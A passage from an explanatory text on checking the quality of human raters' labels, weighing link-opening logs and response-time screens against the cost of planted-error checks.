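The developer programs the log once, and recording each further label takes almost no work. But the log covers only links on the page, and a rater may have searched for the ruling on a phone or known it already. Opening a source also doesn't show that the rater understood it. Some students in the life-support simulation misreported readings they had opened. If payment depends on opening links, raters will open them, and the log will lose its value just as response times do when raters wait.

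### Time as a first screen

Response time is still useful as an easy first screen for impossibly fast labels. Its weaknesses matter less if researchers follow up a fast time with another check instead of deleting the label.

Suppose 100 raters each judge 200 pairs, and software flags 20 raters for often answering too fast to have read much. Checking all 100 raters with ten planted errors each would take 1,000 extra judgments, which cost $500 at 50 cents each. Checking only the flagged raters would cost $100. The check gives experts who work fast a chance to pass, while raters who skim will probably fail.

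This screen misses people who wait, leave tabs open or use an agent with human timing. The developer can also test eight of the other 80 raters, chosen at random, for another $40. If none fails, that is weak reassurance because the sample is small. If several fail, the problem extends beyond fast raters, and the developer has reason to test everyone.
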